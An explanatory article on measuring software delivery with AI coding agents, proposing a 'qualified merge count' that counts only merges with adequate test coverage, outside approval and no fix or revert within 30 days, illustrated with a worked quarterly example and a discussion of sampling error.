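The change fail rate depends on how a team groups its changes into deployments. If an online shop deploys ten changes together and one breaks the checkout, the rate is 100%, but it would be 10% if the shop deployed them separately, even though customers face the same fault. Smaller deployments are good practice, so a falling rate may reflect better habits, an attempt to game the measure, or neither. The rate also leaves out faults that don't need immediate attention, such as a one-cent rounding error.

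Completed issues or features are closer to what users want, but Chen and Stratton found that agents didn't significantly increase them. Counting them requires consistent records, and people can split issues to raise the count as easily as they can split pull requests. Thoughtworks also recommends tracking how often a team can use AI output with minimal rework. This accounts for rework that a merge count leaves out, but a developer who accepts all AI output unchanged will get a perfect score.

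### One qualified count

Several of these conditions can be combined in a single number:

Q = Σ (C × A × S)

The sum is over all merges. C is 1 if tests run at least 80% of the lines the change adds, A is 1 if someone other than the author approved the change, and S is 1 if the change needed no verified fix or revert within 30 days. Otherwise each is 0, so a merge counts only if it meets all three conditions. For an agent's pull request, the developer who directed the agent should count as the author, and approval from another agent shouldn't count.

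Suppose a team merged 80 pull requests last quarter and 100 this quarter:

| Merges left after each step | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merges | 80 | 100 | +25% |
| Diff coverage of at least 80% | 56 | 64 | +14% |
| Also approved by someone else | 49 | 53 | +8% |
| Also no fix or revert within 30 days | 48 | 51 | +6% |

Of this quarter's 100 merges, 36 had too little test coverage, 28 lacked outside approval and five needed a fix. Subtracting all three numbers from 100 would leave 31, which is too low because some merges failed more than one condition. Low coverage had already excluded 17 of the 28 without approval, so the approval condition excludes only 11 more. Three of the five that needed a fix had also been excluded already, so the last condition excludes two more. The order of the steps changes how many merges each one excludes, but 51 merges always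 remain.

The raw count rose 25%, and the qualified count rose 6%. If a faulty change fails the 30-day condition but its repair meets all three conditions, the pair counts as one merge, which is fairer than counting two.

#### Good work that the formula excludes

Documentation, deletions and many configuration changes add no executable lines, so their diff coverage is zero divided by zero, which a badly written program may record as 0%. Suppose this happened to 14 of the 36 low-coverage merges this quarter and six of the 24 last quarter, and that ten of the 14 and four of the six met the other two conditions. Restoring those merges raises the qualified counts to 61 this quarter and 52 last quarter, and nearly triples the reported gain, from 6% to 17%.

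The best solution is to exempt such changes from the coverage condition but not from the others. Configuration changes need particular care because they can bring down a service without adding any lines that a coverage tool can measure. Writing thorough tests for a prototype that a team plans to delete next week wastes time, so it makes sense to leave prototypes out of both counts. A developer working alone has nobody to give outside approval, even when the work is good.

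### The case for a simple count

A qualified count takes more work to produce than a raw one, is available a month later and can still be gamed. When the conditions are combined, readers also can't tell from the count which one caused a change. Harvey advises against relying on any single measure and recommends using several that are in tension with each other, such as deployment frequency and change fail rate.

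A raw count is enough to follow a team's own trend as long as the share of merges that qualify stays the same. In the example, that share fell from 60% to 51%. Had it stayed at 60%, the qualified count would have risen by 25%, as the raw count did.

A company can check for such a change by reviewing a random sample of merges each quarter, which takes far less work than reviewing them all. But small samples miss modest declines. A sample of 50 merges from a large company has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect a fall from 60% to 51%. Detecting that fall would take well over 200 merges from each quarter.
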